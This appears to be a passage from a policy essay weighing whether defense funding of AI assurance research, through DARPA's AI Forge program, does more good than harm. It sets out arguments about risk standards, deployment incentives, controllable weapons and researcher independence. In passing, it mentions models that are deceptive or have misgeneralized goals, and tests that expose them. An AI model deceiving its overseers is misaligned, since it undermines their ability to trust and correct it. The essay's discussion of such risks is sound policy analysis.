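Researchers disagree about whether defense money is good for alignment. Some people in the alignment community welcomed AI Forge as a way to get their research into government and military systems. The military will use capable AI systems whatever academics think, and a flaw in one could kill people. If alignment researchers stay away, people who know less about deception or misgeneralized goals will do the work. The program may also offer computing power and realistic problems that a university could not otherwise get, and its results are supposed to be open, so civilians could use them too.

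Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West make nearly the opposite argument in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). Engineers who build nuclear plants and weapons have long worked to established limits on acceptable risk. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and AI safety organizations have cited an arms race and speculative threats to humanity's existence to justify replacing these limits with vaguer ideas of safety. In their view, this allows military AI to be deployed sooner, and under lower standards than other dangerous equipment has to meet.

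AI Forge's agenda partly supports this. Regulators expect catastrophic failures in large airliners to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Showing this by flying alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure, which isn't feasible, so engineers combine tests with detailed analysis of every part. DARPA asks for ways to estimate the risk of "rare but catastrophic failures," but it doesn't state what risk would be acceptable, so officials couldn't use even an excellent estimate to decide whether to reject a system.

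One reply is that Khlaaf and West want rigorous assurance for AI, and methods for assuring large models mostly don't exist yet. Paying universities to develop those methods is compatible with strict standards and may be necessary to meet them. On this view, the criticism applies more to the people who buy and approve systems than to research funders. It has some force against those people, since the department has cut its independent testing office and told officials to hurry.

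Another objection is that assurance makes weapons easier to deploy. Funders don't dispute this. DARPA presents faster adoption of AI by industry and government as a hypothesis that AI Forge will test. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, several of whom worked in the department's AI office, treat assurance as a way to remove obstacles to adoption. A researcher who wants the military to have fewer autonomous weapons could reasonably conclude that better assurance works against that goal.

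Whether defense-funded assurance research does more harm than good depends partly on numbers that nobody has. Suppose the military would field 100 autonomous systems without better assurance, each with a 2 percent chance of a serious accident in a year, for an expected two accidents a year. If research cuts the chance to 0.5 percent and the military still fields 100 systems, the expected number falls to 0.5. If the military fields 500 because the systems have a better record, it rises to 2.5. In this example, assurance reduces expected accidents as long as the military fields fewer than 400 systems.

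Supporters can argue that assurance research will probably lead to few extra deployments, because the department seems willing to field systems with or without good evidence. The faster it plans to field them anyway, the more likely assurance is to prevent accidents rather than cause extra deployments. A test that exposes a deceptive model also gives a commander a reason not to use it, provided that someone independent enough reports the result.

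But counting accidents leaves out intentional harm. A perfectly controllable weapon does whatever its operator wants, including things that should never happen, so research on control makes illegitimate operations more reliable as well as making legitimate ones safer. Supporters might reply that accurate maps and good radios also help both kinds of operation, and that laws, courts and elections should deal with misuse. Opponents can answer that soldiers and analysts have sometimes refused to take part in abuses, and that obedient machines would remove this check. Research on when a system should refuse would address this concern directly, which makes its absence from the agenda more important.

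The last worry is that researchers who depend on the department for funding may hesitate to criticize it, especially after seeing what happened to Anthropic. In her March ruling, Lin mentioned warnings from outside groups that the government's actions were discouraging open discussion of AI safety. A one-year award makes this worse, because a team has to think about its next application almost as soon as it starts work. A group with several funders would be safer, but NSF, the most obvious alternative for a university, is also a partner in AI Forge and faces a proposed budget cut of more than half.
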